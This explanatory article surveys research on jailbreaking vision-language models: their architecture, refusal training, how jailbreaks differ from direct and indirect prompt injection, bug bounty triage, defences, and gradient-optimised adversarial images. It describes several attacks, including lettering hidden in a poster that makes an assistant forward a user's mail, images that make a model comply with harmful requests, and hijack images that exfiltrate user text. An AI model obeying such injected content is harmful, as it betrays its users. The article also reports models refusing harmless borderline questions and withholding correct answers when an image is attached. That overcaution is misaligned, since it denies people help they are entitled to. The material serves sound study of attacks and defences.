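# Jailbreaking vision-language models, and the bounties paid for prompt-injection reports

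## Background: image inputs, jailbreaks, prompt injection and bug bounties

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that accepts images as well as text. Many chat assistants now run on one, so a user can photograph a bill or a broken appliance and ask about it. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as those for weapon-making instructions. Many also add safety classifiers, which are separate models that check inputs or outputs and block those they judge harmful. A jailbreak is an input that lets a user get past these protections. In prompt injection, a related attack on products built around a model, text from an untrusted source displaces the instructions the product should follow. Google and other companies pay outsiders who privately report some of these attacks, through bug bounties, also called vulnerability reward programs (VRPs). Whether a report earns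 a payment depends largely on which kind of attack it describes.

### How a VLM reads a picture

A typical VLM has three components that run in sequence, as described in *Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026). A vision encoder E turns an image I into a series of vectors (lists of numbers), X = E(I). A projector P maps those vectors into the input space of the language model, Z = P(X). The language model then generates an answer from Z and the user's text.

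The encoder usually cuts the image into a sequence of patches, which are small squares of fixed size. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field, gives 16 by 16 pixels as an example. The encoder converts each patch into a vector and then refines the vectors by self-attention, in which every vector takes in information from the others. Researchers call the results visual tokens. Each token still corresponds to a place in the image but may also carry context from the rest of it, as *ConvCue* (2026) explains.

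Google has published the weights of the Gemma 3 family of models. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), Gemma 3's image encoder has about 417 million parameters and takes images of 896 by 896 pixels. It divides each image into a 64 by 64 grid of 4,096 patches, each measuring 14 by 14 pixels. The model then averages neighbouring patches to reduce the grid to 16 by 16, so the language model receives 256 visual tokens per image, one for each block of 56 by 56 pixels.

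Gemma 3's projector is a single linear map, a matrix multiplication that gives the image vectors the width the language model expects. Other models use a small neural network, or a more elaborate projector that uses a set of query vectors to pick information out of the image. Text conversion is simpler: the model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector for each. The model then places the image and text vectors end to end and passes the whole sequence through the same layers, as *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes. Flamingo and CogVLM are exceptions that feed visual information directly into the language model's layers, as *Inference Optimal VLMs Need Fewer Visual Tokens and More Parameters* (2024) notes.

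The language model thus receives the picture as vectors, not as a written description that someone could inspect beforehand. If the picture contains legible writing, the vectors can convey what it says. Pixel values can also be changed in tiny steps, whereas text consists of discrete tokens. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), that this lets an attacker apply gradient methods, the calculus-based techniques also used in training, directly to an image. Image and text vectors also tend to occupy separate regions inside the model, a separation known as the modality gap.

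### How models learn to refuse

Developers first pre-train a language model to predict text, using very large collections of it. This gives the model most of its abilities, including unwanted ones. The model learns to refuse requests in later training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train it on example answers, some of which decline a request. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, and the model is trained to produce answers like the ones they prefer. *When Safety Overrides Vision* (2026) also lists constitutional training, in which written principles guide how answers are judged.

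Safety training gives the model a tendency learned from examples, not a list of banned topics to consult, and that tendency can fail on inputs unlike the examples. Vassilev and colleagues describe a family of jailbreaks that work this way, called "mismatched generalization", in which the input is outside the range of the safety training but the model can still understand it. Their examples include a request translated into a less common language. A request made partly through an image may also be one that the model understands but its safety training doesn't cover.

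Such a gap is likely because much of the refusal training has used text. A developer often starts with a finished language model, attaches an image encoder, and trains the combination on pairs of images and text to follow instructions about pictures (visual instruction tuning). The survey *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Pantazopoulos and colleagues of three VLMs and the language models they were built on. The visual training made harmful answers more likely, which Pantazopoulos and colleagues attributed to forgetting. Refusal also seems to depend mainly on components tied to text. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) reports that in ten VLMs, switching off between 48 and 130 text-safety neurons per model cut refusals by 9 to 33 percentage points, while switching off visual-safety neurons had no systematic effect.

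Gatys and Palaskar (2026), in *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models*, tested how much refusals depend on the format of the requested answer. They built 15,401 matched pairs of harmful requests about pictures, with one request in each pair asking for an answer in words and the other asking the model to mark a point or draw a box on the image. Averaged over five VLMs, refusal rates were 31 to 59 percentage points lower for requests for points or boxes, depending on the subject. Further training that covered this format raised refusal rates for it in two models, by 77 to 95 percentage points on two test sets and by 64 to 85 on a third that the training had left out. The experiment varied the format of the output rather than the input, but it suggests that gaps in training can cause missing refusals and that developers can fix them.

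*ContraSafe-VL* (2026) presents training data in which the question stays the same and the picture changes, so that the model has to learn when the picture matters. In an invented example, the answer to "How do I open this?" should depend on whether the picture shows a jam jar or a stranger's front door. The dataset addresses cases where models overlook a warning sign in a picture and cases where they refuse a harmless question because the picture looks sensitive.

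### One picture, three attacks

Suppose a travel company offers an assistant built on a VLM. In the system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the conversation, the company tells the assistant to keep its discount rules confidential. A customer has given the assistant access to her email. The picture is a music festival poster to which somebody has added a few lines of text.

In a jailbreak, the customer herself adds a request for weapon-making instructions to the poster, then tells the assistant to answer what is on it. If it does, she has defeated the model's safety training. The potential victims are people outside the conversation.

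In a direct prompt injection, the customer again writes the lines, but this time uses them to tell the assistant to ignore the company's instructions and reveal the discount rules. Safety training doesn't block this request because discount rules aren't dangerous, but revealing them harms the company.

In an indirect prompt injection, a stranger might write instructions on an image of a poster, in lettering too faint for a person to notice, and email it to a customer who uses an AI assistant. When she asks the assistant to summarize her new messages, it processes the poster, treats the writing as an instruction, and forwards her correspondence to the stranger. The customer is the victim in this attack, and she may never find out about it.

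*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) formally distinguishes jailbreaks from direct injections. Let O be the set of objectives that the assistant may pursue in at least some context, and let o be the objective in the user's prompt. In a jailbreak, o is outside O. A request for help with a biological weapon is a jailbreak because no context makes that help acceptable. In a direct injection, o is in O but conflicts with higher-priority instructions. Revealing pricing rules, for instance, might be acceptable when the user is an internal auditor. An assistant that withstands every jailbreak can therefore still be vulnerable to direct injection. The stranger's poster is an indirect injection, which differs from both in its source. According to *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026), the person giving the instruction in a jailbreak or direct injection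 is an authenticated user, while the author of an indirect injection has no authority to instruct the assistant.

Prompt injection works because instructions and data reach the model through one channel. Vassilev and colleagues compare it with SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a database runs text typed into a form as a command. Database programmers can keep commands and data apart, but a language model has no equivalent barrier and settles conflicts between instructions by learned behaviour. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) classes this weakness as a "confused deputy" problem, in which a program with authority acts for someone who has none. Developers mark the parts of a prompt with role labels, but research by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, which the software developer Simon Willison summarised in 2026, indicates that models cannot reliably tell privileged text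 from untrusted input.

Writers have not always distinguished jailbreaking from prompt injection. Willison (2024) complained that people kept saying "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a note on an earlier edition of the NIST taxonomy, he objected that the taxonomy classified jailbreaks under injection. The 2025 edition groups jailbreaks and direct injections under the heading "direct prompting attacks". *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) still described "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection" as "often conflated".

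A jailbreak is defined by its goal and a prompt injection by its mechanism, as *SoK* (2026) observes, so one input can be both. For example, a stranger's poster could carry injected instructions to do something that the assistant's safety training would otherwise block. But a forbidden request typed into a model that has no developer's or user's instructions to override is not an injection, however the attacker phrases it.

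### How researchers describe an attack's strength

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR). Researchers take a set of forbidden requests, apply the attack to each, and have judges (people or another model) decide whether the response amounts to harmful compliance:

ASR = responses judged harmful ÷ requests tested

An attack success rate (ASR) is hard to interpret without its test conditions, because it depends on which requests the researchers chose, how strict the judges were and how many tries each request got. Suppose an attack succeeds on 5% of single tries. If the researchers allow ten independent tries per request and count any success, the rate rises to 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many published conclusions about which system is safer, or which attack is stronger, rest on mismatched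 comparisons of this sort or on measurements of low validity.

The attacker's access to the model matters as much. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute how each change to the input alters the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and look at the outputs, like anyone using a commercial assistant. Vassilev and colleagues reserve "white-box" for attacks with full knowledge of the system, including its training data, and call the cases in between gray-box.

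An attacker can build an input on a model whose weights she has, then try it on one whose weights she lacks. If it works there too, the attack has transferred. Transfer lets attackers use publicly released weights to develop attacks on closed products. A universal jailbreak, by contrast, is a single technique that unblocks a whole class of forbidden requests, whether or not it also works on other models.

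### From discovery to publication

Bug bounties are much older than chat assistants. Google has run its general program for web services since November 2010, and the procedure for AI flaws follows the same pattern.

A researcher who discovers that a poster can make an assistant forward mail has to confirm this without hurting anyone. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, in an edition that predates the separate AI program the company opened in October 2025, allow researchers to target only their own accounts, so she would mail the poster from one of her accounts to another. She would then report the flaw privately through a form, with a short proof of concept (a minimal demonstration that the attack works).

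Engineers then triage the report, sorting it as valid, invalid, duplicate or out of scope and judging its severity. OpenAI runs separate bounties for security flaws and safety flaws, and its teams can move reports between them. When several people report the same flaw to Google, it rewards whoever reported it first.

AI flaws are hard to reproduce because the same input does not always produce the same output. Google's bounty team wrote in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (2024) that they sometimes could not reproduce an attack even with a clear video of it. Closely related models respond differently, and a change in fine-tuning can make a flaw disappear and later return. Staff may not know whether a report is wrong or the attack works only one time in a hundred. In the second case, an engineer who makes a hundred independent attempts still has about a 37% chance of never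 seeing it work.

If the engineers confirm the report, they pass it to the team responsible for the product. The fix may be more training or a new filter, but it doesn't have to change the model. Vassilev and colleagues recommend designing systems on the assumption that a model exposed to malicious actors will produce malicious output. In the poster example, the assistant could be required to ask the customer before it sends any mail.

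A panel sets the reward, which at Google depends on the attack's impact and probability. The finder may also publish, a policy Google's bounty team sums up as "we buy bugs, not silence". To stay eligible for payment, she has to give the company time to fix the problem before publishing.

### Why the distinction decides who gets paid

This procedure suits a flaw with an identifiable victim. With the stranger's poster, an engineer can check whether mail left the customer's account, estimate the damage, and test whether the fix stops the attack. The jailbreak poster gives the engineer much less to check, because the finder asked for forbidden text and received it in her own session. If another finder reports different wording the next day, it is unclear whether that counts as a new flaw or the old one. Blocking both wordings may leave many others that still work.

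Google has left jailbreaks out of its program for reasons like these, and OpenAI draws a similar line in its public safety bounty. According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*, OpenAI accepts reports of third-party text that can reliably hijack a victim's agent but not reports of jailbreaks, although it periodically runs private campaigns for other issues. An excluded jailbreak can still be the more harmful attack, since working instructions for a weapon could do far more damage than one leaked mailbox. But that damage would happen later, to people engineers can't identify during triage.

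Direct injection may or may not qualify for a bounty. Google's older rules covered extracting a system prompt only if the prompt contained sensitive information. A customer who got the assistant to reveal its system prompt could have qualified for a reward if the prompt contained a password, but not if it contained only an instruction to sound cheerful.

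## Measurements inside models: why an image can change a refusal

Adding an image to a request can change whether a VLM refuses it, and researchers have four main explanations. One is the modality gap, which may prevent a language model that learned to refuse harmful text from recognising the same request when part of it is an image. A second, related explanation is that the image shifts the model's activations in a direction associated with harmless requests. A third is that safety training includes too few images. Finally, a model may react to the presence of an attachment, whatever it shows.

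Researchers have mostly used the modality gap, the activation shift and missing training to explain why images make refusals rarer. But attaching an image can also make refusals more common, and several commercial models refuse harmless requests much more often when a blank image is attached.

### How an image can make a harmful request look safe

At each layer, a language model computes a vector, called an activation, for every token. Researchers often study the activation of the prompt's last token, because the model produces the first word of its answer from it. *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (Zou, Kang and colleagues, 2025) compares these activations for requests with an image and for the same requests with a written caption in place of the image. The comparison covers two open models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B, each with about 7 billion parameters.

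The researchers first trained a simple linear classifier, or probe, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones using the model's activations. It classified about 90% of text requests correctly, but only about 65% of requests with images. They then tested a text-trained probe on requests with images. It wrongly labelled about 70% of the harmful requests as harmless, but only about 5% of the harmless ones as harmful.

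To measure this tendency, Zou and colleagues defined a safety direction s, the difference between two average activations:

s = mean(harmless text requests) − mean(harmful text requests)

For any one request, the shift m caused by the image is the difference between its activation x with the image and its activation with the caption:

m = x(image) − x(caption)

They compared the average shift with s using cosine similarity, which is 1 when vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. The similarity was above 0.7 for harmful requests that the model answered and below 0.2 for those it refused. Blank images also produced a shift towards the safe side, which Zou and colleagues took as evidence that the visual input itself causes the shift, not what a picture shows.

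Their remedy, ShiftDC, removes only the part of m that lies along s. That part is the projection of m onto s:

(m·s / ‖s‖²) s

Here m·s is the dot product and ‖s‖ is the length of s. ShiftDC subtracts the projection from x(image) and passes the result to the later layers. It needs no training, but the model has to write a caption for each image and process the captioned request as well.

Two dimensions are enough to show the calculation, although real activations have thousands. Suppose harmless text requests average (5, 6) and harmful ones average (2, 2), so s = (3, 4) and ‖s‖² = 25. One harmful request has activations of (2, 2) with a caption and (9, 3) with the image, so m = (7, 1). The dot product m·s is 7 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 25, so the projection is (25/25) × (3, 4) = (3, 4). Subtracting it from (9, 3) gives (6, −1).

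The dot product of an activation with s gives its position along the safety direction. The average harmless text request scores 39 and the average harmful one scores 14. The image moved the harmful request from 14 to 39, where it looks like a harmless request, and the correction brings it back to 14. The correction doesn't change the rest of the shift, (4, −3), which is perpendicular to s. Zou and colleagues expect this part to carry the visual information the model needs to answer questions about the picture.

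The researchers tested ShiftDC on five open models with two sets of harmful requests. MM-SafetyBench puts the harmful part of each request in an image, as a generated picture, text or both, while FigStep puts the whole request in an image as text. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, ShiftDC cut the attack success rate from 69.3% to 39.7% for the MM-SafetyBench images containing only text, and from 62.4% to 8.5% for FigStep. The model's scores on ordinary visual tasks barely changed. In the four models they checked for false alarms, the share of harmless inputs labelled unsafe rose by at most 1.6 percentage points.

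An image's content seems to matter more than the blank-image result suggests. Generated pictures changed attack success by between −4.7 and +2.6 points compared with text alone, depending on the model, whereas lettering raised it by 19 to 25 points. This fits less well with the explanation that visual input as such makes harmful requests look safe, because generated pictures should then have raised attack success too.

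### What restored refusals prove

ShiftDC changes the model's activations but not its weights or the user's request, so when refusals return, the changed activations must be responsible. This is better evidence than a correlation, and it shows that a request's position along s, or something that moves with it, influences whether the model refuses. The image's shift along s may still not have caused the original failure, because a strong enough push towards refusal might block a harmful answer whatever had produced it.

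One check is to push activations by the same amount in a random direction. *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* (2026) did this for defences of the same general type. The random push left refusals almost unchanged on average, while the directed intervention raised refusals specifically in 13 of 15 test conditions, or 11 after a correction for multiple comparisons. The direction of the push therefore clearly matters, but the audit doesn't establish why refusals had failed.

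The captions also make ShiftDC's results harder to interpret. After the correction, a request has exactly the same position along s as its captioned version, as in the example, where both score 14. The caption may name the harmful content in words that safety training did cover. Zou and colleagues also tested ECSO, an earlier defence that converts the image into text so that the language model's own safeguards apply. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, it reduced attack success for the MM-SafetyBench lettering to 43.0%, close to ShiftDC's 39.7%. Much of ShiftDC's benefit could therefore come from putting the picture's content into words, which would be as consistent with missing safety training as with an activation shift.

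Even an accurate probe may pick up information that the model doesn't use. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) cites work showing that models encoded harmfulness and refusal separately, and other work where changing a direction found by a probe had no effect on behaviour. A model could therefore encode a request as harmful and still answer it. Measurements of refusal itself are more informative. *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality* (2026) found that the refusal signal in Qwen3-VL-32B was strong for harmful text, weaker for harmful images, and almost absent for requests disguised by visual substitution.

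### The gap that pretraining leaves

If the modality gap weakens refusals, models with a wider gap should give more harmful answers. Yang, Stice and colleagues (2025) tested this on several open models in *Bootstrapping LLM Robustness for VLM Safety via Reducing the Pretraining Modality Gap*. They measured the gap by comparing the distributions of image and text vectors at every layer of the language model. To measure safety, they used 750 harmful prompts from the HADES test set, each with a related image from the web, and calculated the share of responses that a judge model labelled harmful.

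This unsafe rate correlated at 0.71 with the gap in the finished models and at 0.78 with the gap after pretraining alone. The two gap measurements correlated at 0.93 with each other, which suggests that the differences between models arise in pretraining and persist through later training.

These figures come from very few models. Yang and colleagues say they analysed five but list only four, two of which are versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B. With five data points, a correlation must exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so 0.71 and 0.78 could easily be due to chance.

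Their training experiment is stronger evidence because it changes the gap deliberately. During the pretraining stage that connects the image encoder to the language model, only the projector learns, by helping the language model produce correct captions. The method, ReGap, adds a penalty for distance:

total loss = caption loss + α × distance loss

The distance loss is the average squared distance between every image token and every text token in a training pair. The factor α keeps it from overwhelming the caption loss. Before this change, the distances between image and text tokens in LLaVA were more than 30 times those between text tokens.

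ReGap lowered LLaVA's unsafe rate on HADES with web images from 68.3% to 52.0%. Vicuna-7B, the text-only model that Yang and colleagues used as the target, had a rate of 26.1%. Across all seven test conditions, LLaVA's average fell from 50.4% to 44.8%, which closed only about 15% of the gap to Vicuna's 12.4%. On FigStep, the rate barely changed, from 59.0% to 58.8%.

Safety improved more in other models. MiniGPT-4's average unsafe rate on three HADES sets fell from 54.4% to 30.1%, and ShareGPT4V's average over all seven conditions fell from 39.5% to 30.6%. LLaVA lost little general ability, with its average over ten ordinary benchmarks falling from 49.6 to 48.5. A narrower gap does seem to make these models safer, but the LLaVA results leave most of the problem unexplained.

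*VLM-GUARD* (2025) also attributes the problem to the modality gap but intervenes while the model is running. It finds the directions in which the activations for harmful and harmless text questions differ most, then adjusts the activations of new requests along those directions. For requests it detects as harmful, it adds a push towards refusal. Its tests used only LLaVA-1.5-7B. On 100 malicious instructions, the unmodified model had an attack success rate of 15% with text alone and 34% with a blank image. VLM-Guard reduced the blank-image rate to 6%.

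VLM-Guard also reduced the attack success rate for text-only requests from 15% to 4%, and for text-only jailbreak prompts from 42% to 6%. These requests had no image, so there was no modality gap to repair. VLM-Guard apparently makes LLaVA refuse harmful requests more often in general, so its success does little to explain why the blank image had raised attack success by 19 points.

### When a blank image makes a model refuse

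Blank images have the opposite effect on some newer models. In *The Uncontrolled Variable*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) sent each request with and without a plain white image, kept the wording identical, and compared the two results. Within each test condition, every request had the same image file, so the image could carry no information about any particular request. The researchers ran both versions in the same batch because commercial models can vary their answers even at the least random setting.

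The harmless requests included 100 neutral instructions and 100 borderline ones, which sound dangerous but aren't. The borderline requests came from the OR-Bench benchmark, which also supplied 100 harmful requests for comparison. The table gives the results first without the blank image, then with it. The first four models are commercial products accessed through their makers' servers, and the last two are open models that the researchers ran themselves.

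| Model | Neutral requests refused | Borderline harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% → 2% | 12% → 63% | 18% → 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2% → 2% | 12% → 46% | 6% → 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 1% → 14% | 11% → 34% | 11% → 5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0% → 2% | 16% → 13% | 14% → 13% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 2% → 5% | 53% → 82% | 2% → 1% |
| Pixtral 12B | 0% → 1% | 4% → 2% | 48% → 81% |

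Three of the four commercial models refused far more borderline requests when the image was present, while Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly changed. Neutral requests were mostly unaffected, so the three models had lowered the level of apparent risk at which they refuse. The extra refusals mostly affect people who ask legitimate questions about subjects such as privacy, self-harm or violence.

The original borderline sample covered only deception and harassment, because the benchmark file was sorted by category and the researchers had taken requests from the top. They repeated the test on the three affected models with 300 requests from all ten categories. The increases were slightly larger: 52 points for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 36 for GPT-4o mini and 35 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

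Some models' refusal rates depend on which uninformative image is attached. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused borderline requests 22 percentage points more often with a black image than with a white one of the same size. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 28 points more often with a typed description of a mountain landscape than with a blank image of the same shape. GPT-4o mini's refusal rate varied much less with colour, size and content. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the affected models are using a shortcut rather than a consistent policy about attachments. A model might sensibly be more careful with attachments if people attach images more often to risky requests, but it should then respond the same way to every uninformative image.

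A system message that called the image a placeholder and asked the model to disregard it removed only 6 to 12 points of the increase in the three affected commercial models. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had not reacted to the blank image, the message itself caused refusals, which rose from 15% to 47% when the image and the message were used together. With no image at all, refusals rose from 14% to 24% when the system message only told the model to respond to the text, and to 40% when it also said that any attached file was a placeholder. Replacing "file" with "image" made almost no difference.

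The researchers also tested whether longer input could explain the effect. In Qwen3-VL-8B, a large blank image added about 2,300 tokens and raised refusals from 54% to 86%, while the same amount of filler text left refusals at 54%. The effect doesn't require a company's content filter, because Qwen3-VL-8B showed it on the researchers' own server, which had none. Three separate runs gave increases of 32, 28 and 29 points. The researchers chose Qwen3-VL-8B for closer study because it reacted most strongly of the five open models they scanned, so the detailed results may not apply to other models.

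They ran another open model, Gemma 3 12B, both on their own server and through a commercial host, and refusal rates differed by at most 3 points between the two. But the blank image raised Gemma's refusals by only 7 points. The increases in the commercial models were much larger, and those models' servers could still be contributing to them.

Some of the models Zhang and colleagues tested didn't show the effect, and they don't claim it is universal. They can't identify the mechanism because they couldn't see activations in the commercial models. They also didn't measure whether attachments carry information about risk in real use, and they don't rule it out.

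Nor do they say that the extra caution does more harm than good. That depends on the share of requests that are harmful, π, and on how much worse a harmful answer is than a false refusal. The break-even ratio k is:

k = ((1 − π) / π) × (added false refusals / prevented harmful answers)

For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the blank image added 51 false refusals per 100 borderline requests and prevented 18 harmful answers per 100 harmful requests. If 1% of requests were harmful, one harmful answer would have to be about 280 times as bad as one false refusal for the image to be worthwhile. For GPT-4o mini, the figure would be about 670. These calculations treat all harmless requests as borderline, but most real requests are probably closer to the neutral set.

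### Correct answers that models withhold

Extra caution can also keep a model from answering simple questions about a picture. *When Safety Overrides Vision* tested three open models on harmless questions from three standard visual benchmarks, with and without an instruction to abstain when the answer was uncertain or not visible. The instruction concerned unsupported answers, not dangerous requests. On the VQA-v2 benchmark, it raised the share of questions the models declined to answer from 0% to 32% for Qwen3-VL-8B, from 7% to 44% for Phi-3-Vision, and from 0% to 13% for LLaVA-1.6-7B.

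In the study, Gupta and Chakraborty tested whether the models had stopped using the picture or were using it without reporting what it showed. They corrupted each image and measured how much this changed the model's score for the first token of its response. The picture still influenced that token even when the model abstained. When a model abstains, the first token usually belongs to the refusal, so the test shows that the picture affects the refusal, but not that the model has the right answer available.

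Changing the activations gave more direct evidence. The researchers computed a refusal direction from the difference between activations when the model abstained and when it answered, then subtracted that direction as the model responded. On VQA-v2, Qwen3-VL-8B's correct answers rose from 63% to 81% and its wrong answers from 5% to 10%. The model had therefore been abstaining on many questions it could answer correctly. Changes to later layers had the largest effect, which suggests that the model decides whether to abstain after much of the visual processing.

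The result was less favourable on POPE, a benchmark of questions about whether an object is in a picture. The same intervention raised Qwen3-VL-8B's correct answers from 41% to 68%, but it also raised wrong answers from 3% to 33%, so about half of the additional answers were wrong. Some of the abstentions on POPE may have reflected real uncertainty, and removing them lowered the model's accuracy on the questions it answered.

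### Which explanations fit together

The modality gap and the activation shift are compatible because the gap is only a distance, while the shift also has a direction. Distance alone doesn't determine whether an image makes refusals more or less likely. A large gap could produce a shift that is mostly perpendicular to s and has little effect on safety, or one that moves harmful requests towards the safe side. ReGap may help because it reduces the whole shift, including the part along s, though Yang and colleagues didn't measure that part.

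Missing safety training could explain why a model never learned to correct such a shift. Pantazopoulos and colleagues attributed the loss of safety after visual training to forgetting, but Zou and colleagues cite two studies in which the language model inside a VLM lost little of its safety on text. If those studies are right, the main weakness is that refusal extends poorly to images. Gatys and Palaskar restored refusals for pointing and drawing tasks through further training, which also supports a training explanation. An activation shift is still possible, because the training could have worked by changing how the model represents those requests.

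The same geometry could also produce the attachment effect, even though that effect makes models more cautious. In the worked example, the midpoint between harmful and harmless requests is 26.5. Suppose a model had learned to associate attachments with risk, so that any image lowered a request's score by 5. A neutral request at 39 would drop to 34 and still look harmless, while a borderline request at 30 would drop to 25 and cross the midpoint. This would reproduce the pattern in the table, with large changes for borderline requests and small ones for neutral requests.

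That is a conjecture, but some evidence suggests that activations can move this way. Zou and colleagues found that AdaShield, a prompt-based defence that tells the model to inspect images carefully, pushed both harmful and harmless requests towards the unsafe side. The attachment effect itself has not been tested at the level of activations. Qwen3-VL-8B would be a good model to test because it shows the effect and its weights are public.

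The direction of the effect also seems to depend on how developers trained a model. Zhang and colleagues tested three generations of Qwen's VLMs and found increases in borderline refusals of 8, 1 and 28 points, from oldest to newest. Only the last increase was statistically significant. Each release changed the safety training, the image encoder and the pretraining data together, so the comparison can't show which one was responsible.

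This makes it risky to apply results from open models to closed ones. The evidence for ShiftDC, ReGap and VLM-Guard comes from open models released in 2023 and early 2024, most with about 7 billion parameters. A blank image made LLaVA-1.5-7B less safe in the VLM-Guard experiment, and Zhang and colleagues found the same effect with their harmful requests, as attack success against the model rose from 37% to 76%. Attack success against the four commercial models stayed about level or fell.

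The commercial results don't cover the makers' newest or most capable models, and a blank image is a poor guide to what an attacker's image can do. Even in Qwen3-VL-8B, the blank image's effect depended on how a harmful request was written. On a separate set of 100 plainly worded harmful requests, it reduced attack success from 17% to 7%. When the researchers disguised the same requests as computer code, attack success rose from 63% to 73% with the blank image, but the rise narrowly missed statistical significance.

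## Experiments with optimised images: what gradients achieve and whether attacks transfer

Even a blank image can change whether a model refuses a request. An attacker who has the model's weights can use gradients to find pixel values that make a harmful answer more likely. Images made this way have defeated nearly every open model they were made for, but they have transferred far less well to other models, including closed commercial ones.

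### Why pixels suit an attacker better than words

An attacker can follow a gradient directly when optimising an image, because pixel values can change in tiny steps. The gradient shows how much a small change to each colour value would raise or lower the probability of a chosen output. The attacker shifts every value slightly in the direction that makes the output more likely, recomputes the gradient and repeats. With text, the gradient may point towards a slightly different vector at some position in the prompt, but usually no word has that vector, so the attacker has to swap in whole words and check whether they help.

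An image also allows far more variations than a text that takes up a similar number of token positions. *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (Qi, Henderson and colleagues, 2023) compares the two for MiniGPT-4, in which a picture of 224 by 224 pixels takes up 32 token positions. The picture has about 150,000 colour values, so there are roughly 10^362,507 possible pictures, compared with 10^128 possible texts of 32 words from a 10,000-word dictionary.

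Tiny changes add up over that many values. Suppose, as a simplification, that the effects of separate changes add, and that moving one colour value by one step out of 255 raises the logarithm of an output's probability by 0.00001. Moving all 150,000 values by one step, which nobody would notice in the picture, raises the logarithm by 1.5 and makes the output about 4.5 times as likely.

In general form, the attacker looks for the change δ that maximises

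Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | x + δ, qᵢ), subject to |δⱼ| ≤ ε for every colour value j

Here x is the starting picture and x + δ is the altered one. Each qᵢ is a request, yᵢ is the output the attacker wants in response, and p is the probability the model assigns to that output. The bound ε is the most that any colour value may change. The optimisation changes the image while keeping the model's weights fixed, which is the reverse of training. Summing over many requests favours a universal jailbreak over an image that works on a single request.

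How much ε matters depends on who the attacker is. A customer jailbreaking her own assistant can upload an image of coloured noise, because she doesn't need to deceive anyone. Someone who emails a poster to a stranger needs a small ε so that the image still looks like a poster.

### What the experiments of 2023 achieved

In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) asked whether chat models that behave well with ordinary users still do when someone searches for the worst possible input. They first tried text attacks. Two existing methods, allowed to change up to 30 tokens, made the chat model Vicuna produce toxic language in at most 8% of attempts.

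To check whether the text attacks failed because Vicuna was robust or because the attacks were weak, the researchers tried them on GPT-2, an older model, using problems that a brute-force search had already solved. The better of the two methods solved 11% of these problems, and 31% when it could use ten times as many tokens. The attacks were too weak for their failure to be much evidence of a model's safety.

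With images, the attack succeeded every time on three open VLMs: MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and LLaMA Adapter. LLaVA needed the smallest changes, on average between a fifth and a third of what the others needed. However, Carlini and colleagues counted any output containing a chosen toxic phrase as a success, which is a low bar. When they asked the attacked model about getting away with murder, it complied but gave rather poor advice, which they attributed to its limited ability.

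They conjectured that better text attacks would work as well as image attacks. The following month another team published GCG, which optimises a string of text on open models, and reported that its strings also worked on GPT-4, Claude 2 and Bard. After that result, it was natural to expect that optimised images would transfer to other models too.

Qi and colleagues came closer to a full jailbreak. They optimised a single image to raise the probability of 66 insulting sentences about a gender, a race and humanity as a whole, then gave it to MiniGPT-4 with each of 40 harmful instructions that they had not used in the optimisation. They sampled ten responses to each instruction and judged them by hand. Under the tight limit in the table, each colour value could change by up to about 6% of its range.

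| Kind of instruction | Ordinary image | Optimised image, tight limit | Optimised image, no limit | Optimised text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on identity groups | 26.2% | 61.5% | 78.5% | 58.5% |
| Disinformation | 48.9% | 58.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| Violence and crime | 50.1% | 80.0% | 84.0% | 24.0% |
| Malice towards humanity | 20.0% | 50.0% | 63.3% | 26.7% |

The 66 sentences contained no disinformation and no instructions for crimes, yet the image made MiniGPT-4 more likely to comply with requests for both. Qi and colleagues compare this to prompt tuning, which adapts a model to a task by optimising its input instead of its weights. They say the image had adapted the model to a general mode of harmful behaviour. The optimised text took about 12 times as much computation as the image and did worse in nearly every comparison.

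MiniGPT-4 was an easy target. With an ordinary image it already complied with half of the requests about violence and crime, so the attack removed a defence that was already weak. The researchers also attacked a version of LLaVA whose language model had received more thorough safety training. On a benchmark that invites toxic continuations, the attack raised the share of its outputs with toxic content from 9% to 52%.

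A few months later, in *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023) studied how strangers could take over someone else's assistant, rather than how users jailbreak a model. They made images for LLaVA, each meant to produce one of four behaviours whatever the user typed. One image made the model output an exact sentence directing the user to a malicious website. Another made it copy the user's text into a command that would email it to the attacker. A third made it comply with harmful requests, and a fourth made it answer as though the Eiffel Tower were in Rome.

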